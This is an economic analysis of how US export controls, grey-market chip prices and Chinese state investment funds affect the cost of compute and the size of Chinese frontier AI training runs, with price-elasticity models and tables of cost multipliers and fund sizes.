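A Shanghai company borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) against a single GB300 rack, according to a filing reported in UA.News' *Nvidia Blackwell systems installed at Shanghai data center*. That is around four times Bernstein's figure for the hardware in the older GB200 rack. The loan suggests a higher price, but it isn't a purchase price, and the lender may have had other security.

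The multiplier for cost per FLOP is lower than the markup on the server, because networking equipment still sells at ordinary prices and the Chinese buyer saves on housing and power. In the baseline example, a server bought for $1 million gives a multiplier of 1.5, and one bought for $3 million gives 3.9. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled systems, and if that limited their working life to three years, the $3 million server would have a multiplier of about 6.

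### Rented capacity

Renting has been much cheaper than these purchase prices suggest. In April 2026, a B300 server cost nearly twice as much to buy in China as in the United States, but the rent in China had reached at most 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, or about $38 an hour. IFP's median US cloud rate for the same kind of server was $41 an hour in late 2025.

The owners had probably bought their servers earlier. At a rent of 190,000 yuan a month, an owner would recover the price of a 4 million yuan server in 21 months. Recovering the price of a $3 million server would take almost nine years, and the server would be obsolete by then. Rents were still rising in October, according to Világgazdaság, but a data-centre owner who paid the Shenzhen sellers' asking price would lose money unless rents have risen several-fold since April.

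Rents abroad are harder to establish because the parties seldom publish their contracts, so they have to be estimated from costs. Until the November rule, a data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's chips at the world price. Building one in Kuala Lumpur costs $11.37 per watt, according to Ngo, which is closer to the cost in Silicon Valley than in Shanghai. A Chinese tenant would therefore have paid about as much as an American one, plus any margin the owner charged for the legal risk. That margin might have been up to 30%, but this figure is a guess.

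### Average cost and the cost of the next chip

The $3 million price is for a server bought now, when very few are for sale. By June 2026, Chinese companies owned computing power equal to about 2.6 million H100s, according to Epoch AI figures in UDN's article. They acquired all of it before the November prices. TechSpot reports that DeepSeek, for example, had built up enough Nvidia chips before the most recent bans to keep running full-scale training jobs inside China.

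Suppose a developer owns 9,000 chips bought at the US price and adds 1,000 at six times that price. Its average cost per chip is 1.5 times the US price, but each additional chip still costs six times the US price. The cost of the next chip matters more than the average when the developer decides whether to make a run larger, and it is the p in the profit and scaling-law rules. Using the old chips also has a cost, because the developer could rent them to someone else at the current rate.

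A developer that gets two-thirds of its compute at 1.1 times the American cost and the other third from domestic chips at 2.5 times pays about 1.6 times the American cost on average. At the end of 2026, with licensed H200 sales halted and foreign rentals in doubt, its next unit would probably cost between 2.5 and 4 times the American level. The earlier examples used a doubling of price, which is between the average cost and the cost of the next unit.

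The multipliers in the table are relative to an American developer that buys B300 servers at the US price. The working values are judgements within wide ranges.

| Source of compute | Working multiplier | Plausible range | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad, before the November 2026 rule | 1.1 | 1.0–1.3 | Inferred from costs, with a guess at the owner's margin |
| B300 server rented in China, April 2026 | 1.0 | 0.9–1.5 | Rests on one reported rent, and rents have risen since |
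| H200 bought under licence, before the November halt | 1.6 | 1.4–1.7 | Who bears the tariff; up to 5 if American labs train with 4-bit numbers |
| Domestic chips | 2.5 | 1.3–7 | Utilisation, and what Omdia's range includes |
| Grey-market B300 server, April 2026 | 1.5 | 1.4–2.3 | Prices come from traders, and working life without Nvidia's support is unknown |
| Grey-market B300 server, November 2026 | 4 | 1.5–6 | Asking prices, with few confirmed sales |
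| Average over a large developer's whole stock | 1.6 | 1.1–2.5 | The mix of sources, which companies keep private |

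## The argument that strategic demand barely responds to price

Even a doubling of the cost per FLOP would leave China's largest training runs intact if someone always paid the difference. The case for expecting this has three premises:

1. Frontier AI is worth more to its backers than the profit it earns, because governments see it as a source of national power and companies think they need it to survive.
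2. Developers have no good substitute for compute.
3. The extra cost is small beside the budgets that could pay it.

If all three premises hold, someone pays the higher price and the run stays the same size. The first two mean that η and σ are low in the Hicks-Marshall formula. The third departs from the formula, which uses compute's share of the developer's own costs, and that share is large. The third premise is instead based on the extra cost relative to what a platform company or the Chinese state could spend, which shows that they are able to pay but not that they will.

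### Who makes the argument

IFP comes closest to stating the argument in full. It wrote in its October 2025 report on the B30A that the extra cost of a training cluster, about 20%, could be "easily covered by state subsidies". On the $100 million run, that is about $20 million.

IFP, which opposed allowing the sale, thought a small premium would not deter Chinese companies if they could buy as many chips as they wanted, but it didn't think money could overcome the controls then in force. In the same report, it credits those controls with constraining China's ability to train and deploy frontier models at scale. It estimates that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026, and nobody smuggled any, the United States would obtain 31 times as much computing power as China that year, compared with less than four times as much if it allowed exports of the B30A.

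ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba increasingly regard AI infrastructure as "a strategic asset rather than a discretionary line item", according to Ke Yan, a technology analyst at DZT Research in Singapore, quoted in The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*. A company with that attitude would presumably cut spending on data centres last when costs rose. But Ke was explaining why spending was growing and didn't mention price, and ByteDance's plans in the same article look fairly discretionary. The company was discussing capital expenditure of up to $70 billion for 2026, nearly three times the 2025 figure, but could revise the sum every quarter. It would spend about $100 billion in 2027 only if economic and business conditions were favourable.

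Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, made the best-known statement of this kind in a Chinese interview in July 2024. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, as translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, and he named the bans on advanced chips as the real problem. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, was then funding all of DeepSeek's work, and he had no plans to raise money elsewhere. He also said that China had plenty of capital for innovation but lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people.

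Liang's remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a developer that faces rationing will complain about the shortage whatever its elasticity. His circumstances have also changed. In June 2026 DeepSeek completed a funding round of more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), which it will spend mainly on computing infrastructure, hiring and model development, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). By then he evidently needed money enough to give up his rule against outside investors.

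### Soft budgets and shortages

The most relevant theory comes from the study of socialist economies. In *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems*, the Hungarian economist János Kornai (1979) wrote that a firm trying to produce more can run out of physical inputs, customers or money. He thought the best way to characterise an economic system was by which of these limits firms hit first. He argued that the way socialist economies worked kept reproducing shortages of materials, labour and goods.

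A firm can keep buying until inputs run out only if its money lasts that long. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, explained how it can. A firm has a soft budget constraint when it expects another institution, typically the state, to cover any spending beyond its earnings. The more likely the firm thinks a rescue is, the softer the constraint. The help can come as subsidies, tax exemptions or cheap credit. Kornai concluded that a soft budget constraint weakens a firm's response to prices and can create excess demand under some conditions. The reforming economies he examined were China, Hungary and Yugoslavia.

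In Kornai's terms, Liang was describing a firm at its resource limit. But the US government imposed that limit, and would have done so even if every Chinese developer had covered its own costs. So the chip shortage isn't evidence that Chinese developers have soft budget constraints.

Goldfeld and Quandt (1988) modeled the idea formally in *Budget constraints, bailouts, and the firm under central planning*. Economists later called it the "Kornai effect" when soft budgets raise a firm's demand for inputs. *The Kornai effect and soft budget constraints* (1995) derives conditions for the effect to exist under fixed and random subsidy rates.

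A subsidy can make a firm buy more compute without making it less responsive to price. Suppose the state has always paid half the compute bill of the profit-maximising developer from earlier, with θ = 0.3. The developer plans a bigger run than it would without the subsidy. But when the price of compute doubles, the developer's half doubles too, so it still cuts the run to 37% of the plan, and its elasticity is the same as that of an unsubsidised developer.

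The state might instead refund only the part of the bill that the export controls have added. If the developer is certain of the refund, it does the full run. If it puts the chance at 50%, it expects to pay 1.5 times the old price and cuts the run to 56% of the plan. At 90%, it expects to pay 1.1 times the old price and cuts the run to 87%, which is an elasticity of about -0.2. So a developer that would otherwise be sensitive to price has to be nearly certain of the refund for its demand to barely respond, and a cautious developer would have to be even more certain.

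If a state fund steps in because chips have become more expensive, that is some evidence that demand hardly responds to price. A permanent grant that covers a fixed share of a lab's bill is not evidence of this, although both subsidies would make Chinese spending look high.

### What a race does to demand

The other theoretical support is competition. If a developer that falls behind loses its customers, researchers or investors, it might pay almost anything to keep up.

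DeepSeek's change of mind about outside money looks like an example of strategic demand that barely responds to price. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*, attribute the decision to Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic. But a rival's progress shifts DeepSeek's demand curve, and that shift doesn't show how its demand responds to price.

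Competition can make a developer spend heavily on compute and still leave it sensitive to price. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth $400 million, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined compute. If both pay the same price for compute, each does best by spending $100 million. If the price then doubles for one developer while the other's run stays the same, the first does best by cutting its run to 41% of the planned size, which lowers its spending to $83 million. A developer with a fixed budget would cut its run less, to 50%.

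The elasticity in this model is -½(1 + R/C), where R is the rival's compute and C is the developer's own. A developer with as much compute as its rival has an elasticity of -1, and one with a third as much has an elasticity of -2. A bigger prize leads the developer to buy more compute, which moves the elasticity towards zero, but never past -0.5.

Competition between Chinese developers gives them even less reason to absorb the cost, since the controls make compute more expensive for all of them. If the price doubles for both developers in the model, each still spends $100 million and its run shrinks by half. Neither falls behind the other, so neither needs to spend more to catch up.

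The model's result is very different if the larger run always wins. A developer that knows the size of its rival's run will then match it as the price rises, until the run costs $400 million, four times the original cost. Above that, it will drop out. It behaves as it would with a fixed capability target and a budget equal to the value of the prize. The race argument therefore depends on a developer losing nearly everything if its run is slightly smaller, and on its being able to tell how large a run it needs.

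Liang seems to expect a softer contest, at least within China. In an unofficial transcript of his 2026 meeting with investors, published by Momentum Works as *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he predicts that three or four Chinese developers will end up in serious competition, that the gaps between them needn't be large, and that those who control their costs well will earn a bit more. Liang hasn't confirmed the recording behind the transcript, and Bloomberg had not verified the versions circulating online when it reported on them (Fan and Li 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). If Liang is right, a developer that pays several times the world price for its compute puts its survival at risk.

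### What Beijing wants

A government could value frontier AI more than any company does. But RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) finds that discussion of AI in Beijing is mostly about economic and industrial applications, whereas people in Washington sometimes talk of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The Chinese government wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value to other industries. Chinese leaders also want to use it in the military. At a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping emphasised self-reliance and a hardware and software system that China controls.

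Graylin, Triolo and colleagues give a similar account of the labs in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after they visited an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese labs define AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Regional leaders, who control much of the practical support for AI companies, answer to their superiors for jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A very large training run might count as innovation, but it does little for jobs, business and tax revenue, or social stability.

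All these aims require compute, but few require the largest possible training run. A ministry that wants AI in factories and hospitals can use a model several months behind the frontier and would rather have the chips for inference.

Beijing kept 600,000 H200s out of the mainland and in storage in Hong Kong to reduce its companies' dependence on American chips, which is the best evidence that it does not put frontier AI above every other goal. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the stored chips had nearly a quarter as much computing power as all the chips that Chinese companies owned in June 2026.

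Defenders of the argument can reply that self-reliance is also a strategic aim. Washington can cut off American chips at any time, so Beijing might accept less compute now in return for a supply that nobody can interrupt. On this view, the state would pay almost any price for domestic chips. That may be true, but it means that Beijing will give up some frontier compute for self-reliance. Companies face a similar choice. RAND observes that limited compute forces them to trade progress on their next models against long-term resilience to sanctions.

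*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests a better reply. It argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one lab to match the leading American labs. It projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025. A cluster of 100,000, the size of the largest American training clusters it considered, would take only about 2% of them. If officials gave one developer priority for chips, China's total purchases could fall steeply while its largest training run stayed the same size.

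By mid-2026 this concentration hadn't happened. In the transcript, Liang complains that far too many Chinese companies are building foundation models, which spreads resources thin. Concentration also becomes harder as training runs grow. CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 and concedes that the strategy "will hit a wall in the long run". Two million chips would be more than 40% of its estimate of China's total stock at the end of 2025, although that stock will have grown by 2030.

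### Do private developers expect a rescue?

The platform companies' budgets are large but not necessarily soft. According to The Straits Times, ByteDance made about $50 billion of profit in 2025 and intends to fund much of its capital expenditure from it. It can afford to pay more for compute, but the money belongs to its owners, who would otherwise keep it or invest it elsewhere. Kornai's mechanism applies only if ByteDance expects someone else to cover the loss. That expectation is much more plausible for the state-owned telecoms operators and local computing centres.

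DeepSeek is a harder case. In the transcript, Liang tells investors that "the government won't give me a single cent" and that DeepSeek therefore has to think about surviving as a company. Yet the investors in its first round included a state fund, according to a Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026), a newsletter about China. Liang himself contributed 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, and the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund 1 billion. The fund's contribution was about 2% of the total and was an investment rather than a gift.

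Graylin and colleagues nonetheless describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned, with no conventional business model, and say its valuation rests partly on the expectation that the state will underwrite its long-term success. This is compatible with Liang's remark, because investors might expect a rescue even if he doesn't. They would then provide money on easier terms, giving DeepSeek some of the benefit of a soft budget without much money from the state.

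That benefit is a larger budget, though, and it doesn't grow automatically when chips get more expensive. Liang has raised 50 billion yuan, but he still has to decide how much of it to spend on compute, and every extra yuan spent there is one he can't spend elsewhere. He seems to have felt little pressure for cash in July 2026. DeepSeek had been seeking at least another 10 billion yuan, partly for computing capacity, when it told prospective investors that it was suspending the deal. Fan and Li attribute this in part to Liang's frustration over the leaked comments. If he could put off that much money partly because of a leak, he probably wasn't basing the size of his next training run on what he could afford that month, which is some evidence that money isn't his main constraint.

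State support can also make it harder for a lab to sell abroad. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments both want equity in AI start-ups, and that companies planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can count against them there. Chinese labs earn little at home from text and general assistants, and a growing share of their revenue comes from other countries. A lab that accepts a rescue could therefore lose some foreign customers, whose spending would have reduced its need for state support.

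### Substitutes for compute

The premise that compute has no good substitute holds up fairly well in the short run. When chips are few and weak, companies ration them and run fewer and smaller training and deployment jobs at one time, as RAND describes. They would have less reason to cut back if they could easily use something else.

Labs have more options over a year or two. Graylin and colleagues call the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis", because labs have reorganised their work around it. This includes having engineers adapt models to domestic chips, which makes more of the available chips usable. The labs are thus partly replacing imported hardware with labour.

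Labs can also improve their methods. Liang estimated in the 2024 interview that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods and another to inefficient use of data. A lab that started at that level and closed the whole gap could train an equally good model with a quarter of the compute. But it could do this only once, and many labs would have tried to close the gap even if chips were cheap.

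Data can also replace some compute, but it is expensive. Liang says in the transcript that half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data, that is, preparing examples for the model to learn from. He says that high-quality labelling costs as much in China as in the United States, and that DeepSeek can't afford to do it on the American scale. He thinks the main bottleneck is time, and expects Chinese developers to have largely dealt with the problem within a year. This suggests that σ is low for a developer that must start its training run next month, and noticeably higher for one planning the run after that.

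### When the extra cost stops being small

IFP was probably right that subsidies could cover a 20% premium. But the working estimate of the cost per FLOP of a grey-market B300 server in November 2026 was four times the American level, and a buyer that readily pays 20% more might refuse to pay four times as much. The table shows the run size and total spending at four elasticities for the developer with the $100 million plan.

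| Elasticity | Price rises 20% | Price doubles | Price quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of plan, $120 million | 100% of plan, $200 million | 100% of plan, $400 million |
| -0.2 | 96%, $116 million | 87%, $174 million | 76%, $303 million |
| -0.5 | 91%, $110 million | 71%, $141 million | 50%, $200 million |
| -1 | 83%, $100 million | 50%, $100 million | 25%, $100 million |

At a 20% premium, the four developers are hard to tell apart. Their runs range from 83% to 100% of the planned size, and a modest gain in efficiency would hide the difference. At four times the price, the least sensitive developer's run is four times as large as the most sensitive developer's and costs four times as much. Evidence from the small price differences of earlier years therefore can't show how developers respond to the prices of late 2026.

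The extra cost of paying more than American prices also grows with the size of the training run. For a run that would cost $1 billion at American prices, a 20% premium adds $200 million and a fourfold price adds $3 billion. That $3 billion, for a single run, is more than a third of the $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups that RAND mentions, or about 40% of DeepSeek's record funding round. Frontier training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, so a constant percentage premium more than triples in dollars every year.

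A state willing to pay for grey-market servers will still compare them with other uses of the money. At the working values in the previous section, a sum that buys one unit of computation on grey-market servers would buy 1.6 units on domestic chips and also support Chinese chipmakers. If domestic chips are available and the developer can train on them, the state has little reason to pay the grey-market price.

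Defenders can answer part of this by pointing out that Chinese developers bought most of their chips earlier, so the average cost of their compute is perhaps 1.6 times the American level. If a training run fits within that stock, it costs at most 60% more than it would in the US, and a developer with an elasticity of -0.2 would shrink it by only 9%. But frontier runs are growing so fast that a developer trying to keep pace will soon need more chips at the current price.

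## State investment funds and state-financed hardware

The Chinese state is one of the few bodies rich enough to pay for an AI developer's next chips when the developer can't afford them. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists four sources of finance for AI and related technologies in 2025: companies' own investment, government spending, the state-dominated banks, and equity markets together with state-backed venture funds. The state's funds can invest in any company in the supply chain, from chipmakers to labs, which makes them the obvious candidates to absorb higher costs.

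### From a government budget to a chip

Government guidance funds are investment funds that steer money into industries the government wants to develop. The money comes from ministries, local governments, state-owned companies and policy banks (state banks that lend for government purposes). The best-known fund in this field is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which invests in chips. According to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, its chief backers are the Ministry of Finance and the China Development Bank, a policy bank.

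National funds rarely choose companies themselves. The national venture capital guidance fund, created in 2025, invests in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds typically run by private venture capital firms. The smaller funds then buy shares in companies. A chipmaker might spend the money on equipment, a data-centre owner on servers, and a developer on chips, rent or salaries.

Some state bodies both fund chipmakers and run computing centres. Beijing Jingneng Power Group, a state-owned company, led a funding round of more than 2 billion yuan ($283 million) for the chip start-up Tsing Micro (Caixin Global, 2025). It also runs Beijing's public AI computing centre, which makes it a natural customer for Tsing Micro's chips.

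A share purchase gives a developer a bigger budget, but the next FLOP costs it as much as before. Suppose the price of compute has doubled and a state fund then buys $50 million of new shares in the developer with the $100 million plan. The effect depends on how the developer makes decisions:

- With a fixed budget, it can now spend $150 million, so its run is 75% of the planned size instead of 50%.
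- If it maximises profit, it wanted a run of only 37%, costing $74 million, and already had the money. The run doesn't change.
- If it needs a fixed level of capability, it must find $200 million. The $50 million helps only if someone else supplies the rest.

The developer with a fixed budget gets a larger training run, but another price rise would shrink that run just as sharply. A subsidy that covers part of every compute bill, such as a voucher, instead lowers the price the developer pays.

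Companies may also have to repay equity investment. Wang writes that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, which requires the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as a stock-exchange listing deadline. The founder is also personally liable in about two-thirds of cases. A developer that has signed such a clause is more like a borrower than like the firm in Kornai's theory, which expects the state to cover its losses.

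### What the funds have announced and what they have spent

The Big Fund has had three phases, of 138.7 billion, 204 billion and 344 billion yuan, the last of which began in 2024. Two other national funds with wider mandates followed in 2025. The table uses Wang's figures for their sizes.

| Fund | Announced size | Mandate | Known spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, third phase | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | AI chips and chipmaking equipment | No reliable public total |
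| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Young companies across the AI supply chain, including compute, data and applications | About 1 billion yuan in DeepSeek, plus other deals |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | Start-ups in several priority industries | More than 25 deals by its regional funds, in fields that include chips, quantum technology, medicine and AI |

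The announced size of a state investment fund is usually an amount promised, not yet paid in. Before that money buys any compute, investors have to pay it in, the fund has to find companies to invest in, and those companies have to spend it on compute. Wang puts the committed capital of all Chinese guidance funds at 7.7 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, including partnerships for ordinary infrastructure. Without those partnerships, the funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, or 62% of their 10.39 trillion yuan target, and investors had not yet paid in all of the 6.44 trillion.

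Adding up the sizes of state funds can easily count the same money twice. The national venture guidance fund has three regional funds with registered capital of roughly 30 billion to 47 billion yuan each, but part of that capital comes from the national fund. The national fund aims to mobilise a trillion yuan over its lifetime, ten times its own size, and most of that would have to come from regional governments and private investors.

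The largest figure, 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion), is the least informative. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that China was preparing to spend that much over five years on a national network of data centres, with at least 80% domestic chips. *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, points out that officials had given the same number in January 2025 as a projection of the total investment their infrastructure guidelines would bring about, which needn't all be state money. Trivium calls the sum "peanuts". Spread evenly, it would be 400 billion yuan a year, while Chinese companies were already on course to spend 932 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026).

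凤凰网's summary of the Rhodium report, *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), says that equity investment in Chinese AI had reached 282 billion yuan for the year by 21 August 2026, and that state funds and related institutions supplied about 25% of direct investment in the industry that year. If that share applies to the total, the state invested about 70 billion yuan ($10.5 billion) in under eight months. This is the closest available figure to a total for actual state investment, but it covers the whole industry, and only part of it will have paid for compute.

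### Most of the money goes to chipmakers

Rhodium found that state-linked sources supplied over 60% of the capital invested in China's AI chips and servers. According to 凤凰网's breakdown, the state and state-backed investors provided 47%, and banks, most of them state-owned, provided another 14%.

The state's 60% share appears to be of investment in the chip and server industry, not of China's spending on compute. The companies that buy the hardware mostly pay for it from their own cash, loans and share sales. Banks expect to be repaid, so the 14% they lend isn't a subsidy unless the loans are unusually cheap or the banks forgive them.

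Other sources also report that hardware gets priority. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, by the German research institute MERICS, finds that the semiconductor sector gets the heaviest state support because it needs so much capital. In a note described in The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026), the state-backed investment bank CICC says Chinese investment in AI has concentrated on chips and other underlying technologies because export controls have left the country short of computing power.

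This money can still make compute cheaper. Suppose a chipmaker recovers the cost of a factory over five years. A private investor who wants a return of 15% a year needs about $298,000 back annually for every $1 million invested. A state fund that accepts 5% needs about $231,000, which is 23% less. If the factory accounts for half the price of a chip, the chip could sell for 11% less. Hardware is about 60% of the cost of the Chinese data centre that ChinaTalk analysed, so the cost per FLOP would fall by about 7%.

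A chipmaker with more orders than it can fill has little reason to pass on that saving, and Huawei and Cambricon both raised their prices in 2026. Patient investors probably help more by adding capacity. Rhodium notes that SMIC, a manufacturer that the first phase of the Big Fund helped build up, supplied more domestic chips that year. But a factory takes years to build, so the third phase of the Big Fund could do little for a developer that had to start a training run in 2026.

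Logan Wright, a co-author of the Rhodium report, told CNBC that government money had helped build the hardware base but that the government probably wouldn't want to finance frontier labs directly, according to TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować*. Rhodium expects this to hold even if the state invests more aggressively. UDN reports that Wright also thinks financial limits could matter more than the chip shortage in the long run, which suggests that he doesn't expect the state to cover the shortfall.

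### State shareholders in DeepSeek and Moonshot

The state owns shares in frontier labs and has been buying more. Government-linked investors went from fewer than ten AI deals a year before 2018 to more than 140, according to Fortune (2026), citing the data company PitchBook. These investors and domestic companies now play a more central role in China's AI venture market because foreign investors have pulled back, according to PitchBook (2026).

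Confirmed state investment in DeepSeek's first outside funding round was much smaller than early reports suggested. In May 2026 Fortune described the Big Fund as the lead investor, and Caixin named the national social security fund and Hangzhou's state capital among other potential participants. By the time the round closed in June, the National AI Industry Investment Fund had put in around $150 million, though it had at one point planned to lead the round, according to people familiar with the deal. They spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose article Mint carried as *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. They didn't explain why the fund scaled back, so it isn't clear whether the state lost interest or DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, wanted less of its money.

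The fund contributed only about 2% of the round, while Liang himself put in 20 billion yuan. Shortly before the round closed, Tencent was considering investing 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL 5 billion.

The AI fund got better terms than the larger investors. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, relaying a report by The Information, says the other investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The AI fund invested directly in DeepSeek, can vote, and can sell when it likes. Its vote gives it more say over DeepSeek than the size of its investment would suggest.

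WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), which traces ownership through Chinese corporate filings, independently puts the state's stake in DeepSeek at 0.28% in August 2026. At a $50 billion valuation, that stake is worth $140 million, very close to the reported investment.

The state's stake in Moonshot is larger but held indirectly. Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, none of which is a government body. WireScreen traced the funds and partnerships among them to their owners and found eighteen government bodies with a combined 18.1%. The national social security fund has the largest holding, at 7.4%, while the Shenzhen finance bureau has 2.7% and the city government of Yangzhou has 1%. WireScreen separately records stakes of 4.5% for state enterprises and 3.6% for guidance funds, and warns against adding them to the total.

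The 18.1% figure measures current state ownership of Moonshot's Chinese operating company, not the share of the lab's compute that the state pays for. It excludes the holding company abroad, which has its own investors, and doesn't show what shareholders paid for their shares. Moonshot's valuation rose more than tenfold in the first eight months of 2026, which made existing shares more valuable without giving the lab more money to spend. A pension fund that owns part of Moonshot through a venture fund has also made no commitment to help the lab if chip prices rise.

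More direct state support for model developers may be coming. China Daily reports that Moonshot's new shareholders include the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund, a fund under Shanghai's state-owned Guosheng Group, and China Mobile. China Mobile could matter most for compute, because it owns computing centres and could offer capacity as well as cash. Shanghai state investors also joined a funding round at StepFun, another model developer, in January 2026. WireScreen puts government holdings in Zhipu at 4.9%.

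These stakes count against a strict version of Wright's view, since the state does put money into frontier labs. But he seems to be right about the amounts, at least for DeepSeek, where the state's documented contribution was tiny compared with the founder's. A state shareholding also does not prove that a lab has a soft budget constraint. In June 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly discussing stakes in OpenAI and other American developers (Zhang 2026).

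### The price of using state money

State money often limits what the recipient can buy. In November 2025 Reuters reported guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to investingLive's *China stipulates that state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips* (2025).

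This condition is expensive for an owner that could otherwise have bought licensed H200s. At the working values given earlier, useful compute costs 2.5 times the American level on domestic chips and 1.6 times on H200s. The state would have to pay 36% of the bill for domestic compute to leave the owner no worse off than if it had refused the money and bought H200s. The condition matters less when no H200s are available, which was largely the case at the end of 2026.

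Beijing's own refusal to allow H200 imports had a similar effect on companies that had taken no state money. In April, Trivium China (2026) called the refusal a huge mistake because it protected chipmakers by directly hurting the model companies that buy their chips. The government was therefore increasing some developers' budgets while making their compute scarcer.

### Local projects and idle data centres

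Local governments control much of the money, and many require companies to invest part of it in the local economy. Wang explains that officials usually change posts every three to five years, so they favour projects that show progress before they leave. As a result, companies may have to deliver returns within three to five years, even if a fund has a nominal life of 15 to 20.

State-financed hardware is spread across the country. More than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*. A frontier training run, however, needs many chips in one place, or in a few places with very fast links.

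Some of the centres had few users. In October 2024, The Star's *Tech war* described a glut of AI data centres with mismatched chips, many of them far from the main technology hubs. Companies proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Wang reports that many facilities have since stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and that more than 100 projects have been scrapped. Asia Financial cites a state-linked report that found only about 30% of the country's AI computing capacity in use, and says the state had spent over $6 billion on these data centres. If the state-funded sites matched that average, more than $4 billion of the spending went to unused capacity.

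A data centre that uses 30% of its capacity costs about 3.3 times as much per useful calculation as a full one, apart from a small saving on electricity. For a state owner, that is as bad as a threefold rise in the price of chips. But the state has already paid for the hardware, so a new tenant would add little to its costs, and it could rent out the spare capacity very cheaply.

It is odd that labs desperate for compute didn't fill these centres. Asia Financial attributes this to a shift in demand from training to inference after late 2024, since inference customers want advanced chips close to the cities to avoid delays. That explains why remote sites lost inference customers, but not why labs didn't use them for training, where a delay in reaching users doesn't matter. Weak or mixed chips and small clusters are more likely obstacles to training. RAND criticises the inefficient allocation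 of AI chips to companies and describes a state plan to pool public and private data centres in a national network. Pooling would help with many small jobs more than with one very large training run. Most reports of idle capacity predate the 2026 chip shortage, which may have filled some of the better sites.

Local governments have less money for new projects because income from land sales, which many relied on, has fallen sharply since the property market turned down in 2021. This is probably one reason guidance funds have raised less than two-thirds of their target. A city with a tight budget can still announce a fund, but will find it harder to pay in its share, and harder still to cover the running costs of a half-empty computing centre.

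### How much of a doubling the funds could cover

If the price of compute doubles, a frontier training run that would have cost $1 billion costs $1 billion more. The AI fund's $150 million investment in DeepSeek would cover 15% of that increase if DeepSeek spent all of it on this run. The whole fund is $8.2 billion, about eight times the increase, so the state has enough money to cover one developer for one year if it is willing to concentrate its spending.

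It would struggle to do this every year. Frontier training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, so a developer that keeps pace would need an extra $1 billion in the first year, $3.5 billion in the second and $12.3 billion in the third. The AI fund could cover the first two years and 30% of the third. Diverting the third phase of the Big Fund and the venture guidance fund as well would bring the total to about $70 billion, which would last four years but leave very little for chipmakers, other developers or any other industry.

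A research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a think tank, projects that China will spend $160 billion on AI capital expenditure in 2026 and another $60 billion on training and inference (The Korea Times, *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*, 2026). The $60 billion may include rent for hardware already counted in the $160 billion, so it is safer to use the $160 billion alone.

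If the price doubled and companies still bought the same amount, they would need another $160 billion a year. If the 2026 figure already reflects a doubling, the extra cost is half that figure, or $80 billion. The table compares both amounts with the money the state might provide. The first two rows spread the announced sums evenly over five years, and the third assumes that state-linked equity investment continued at the same pace as in the period up to August 2026.

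| State money | Amount per year | Share of a $160 billion extra cost | Share of an $80 billion extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI fund | $1.6 billion | 1% | 2% |
| All three national funds | $14 billion | 9% | 17% |
| State-linked equity investment in AI | $16 billion | 10% | 20% |

These shares are upper limits, because they assume that all the money is spent on compute and that none of it is already in the spending total. Even so, the effect on quantity is small. Suppose buyers had fixed budgets totalling $160 billion and the state added $16 billion. If the price doubled, they could buy 55% of the compute they had planned instead of 50%, and the measured elasticity would be -0.86 instead of -1.

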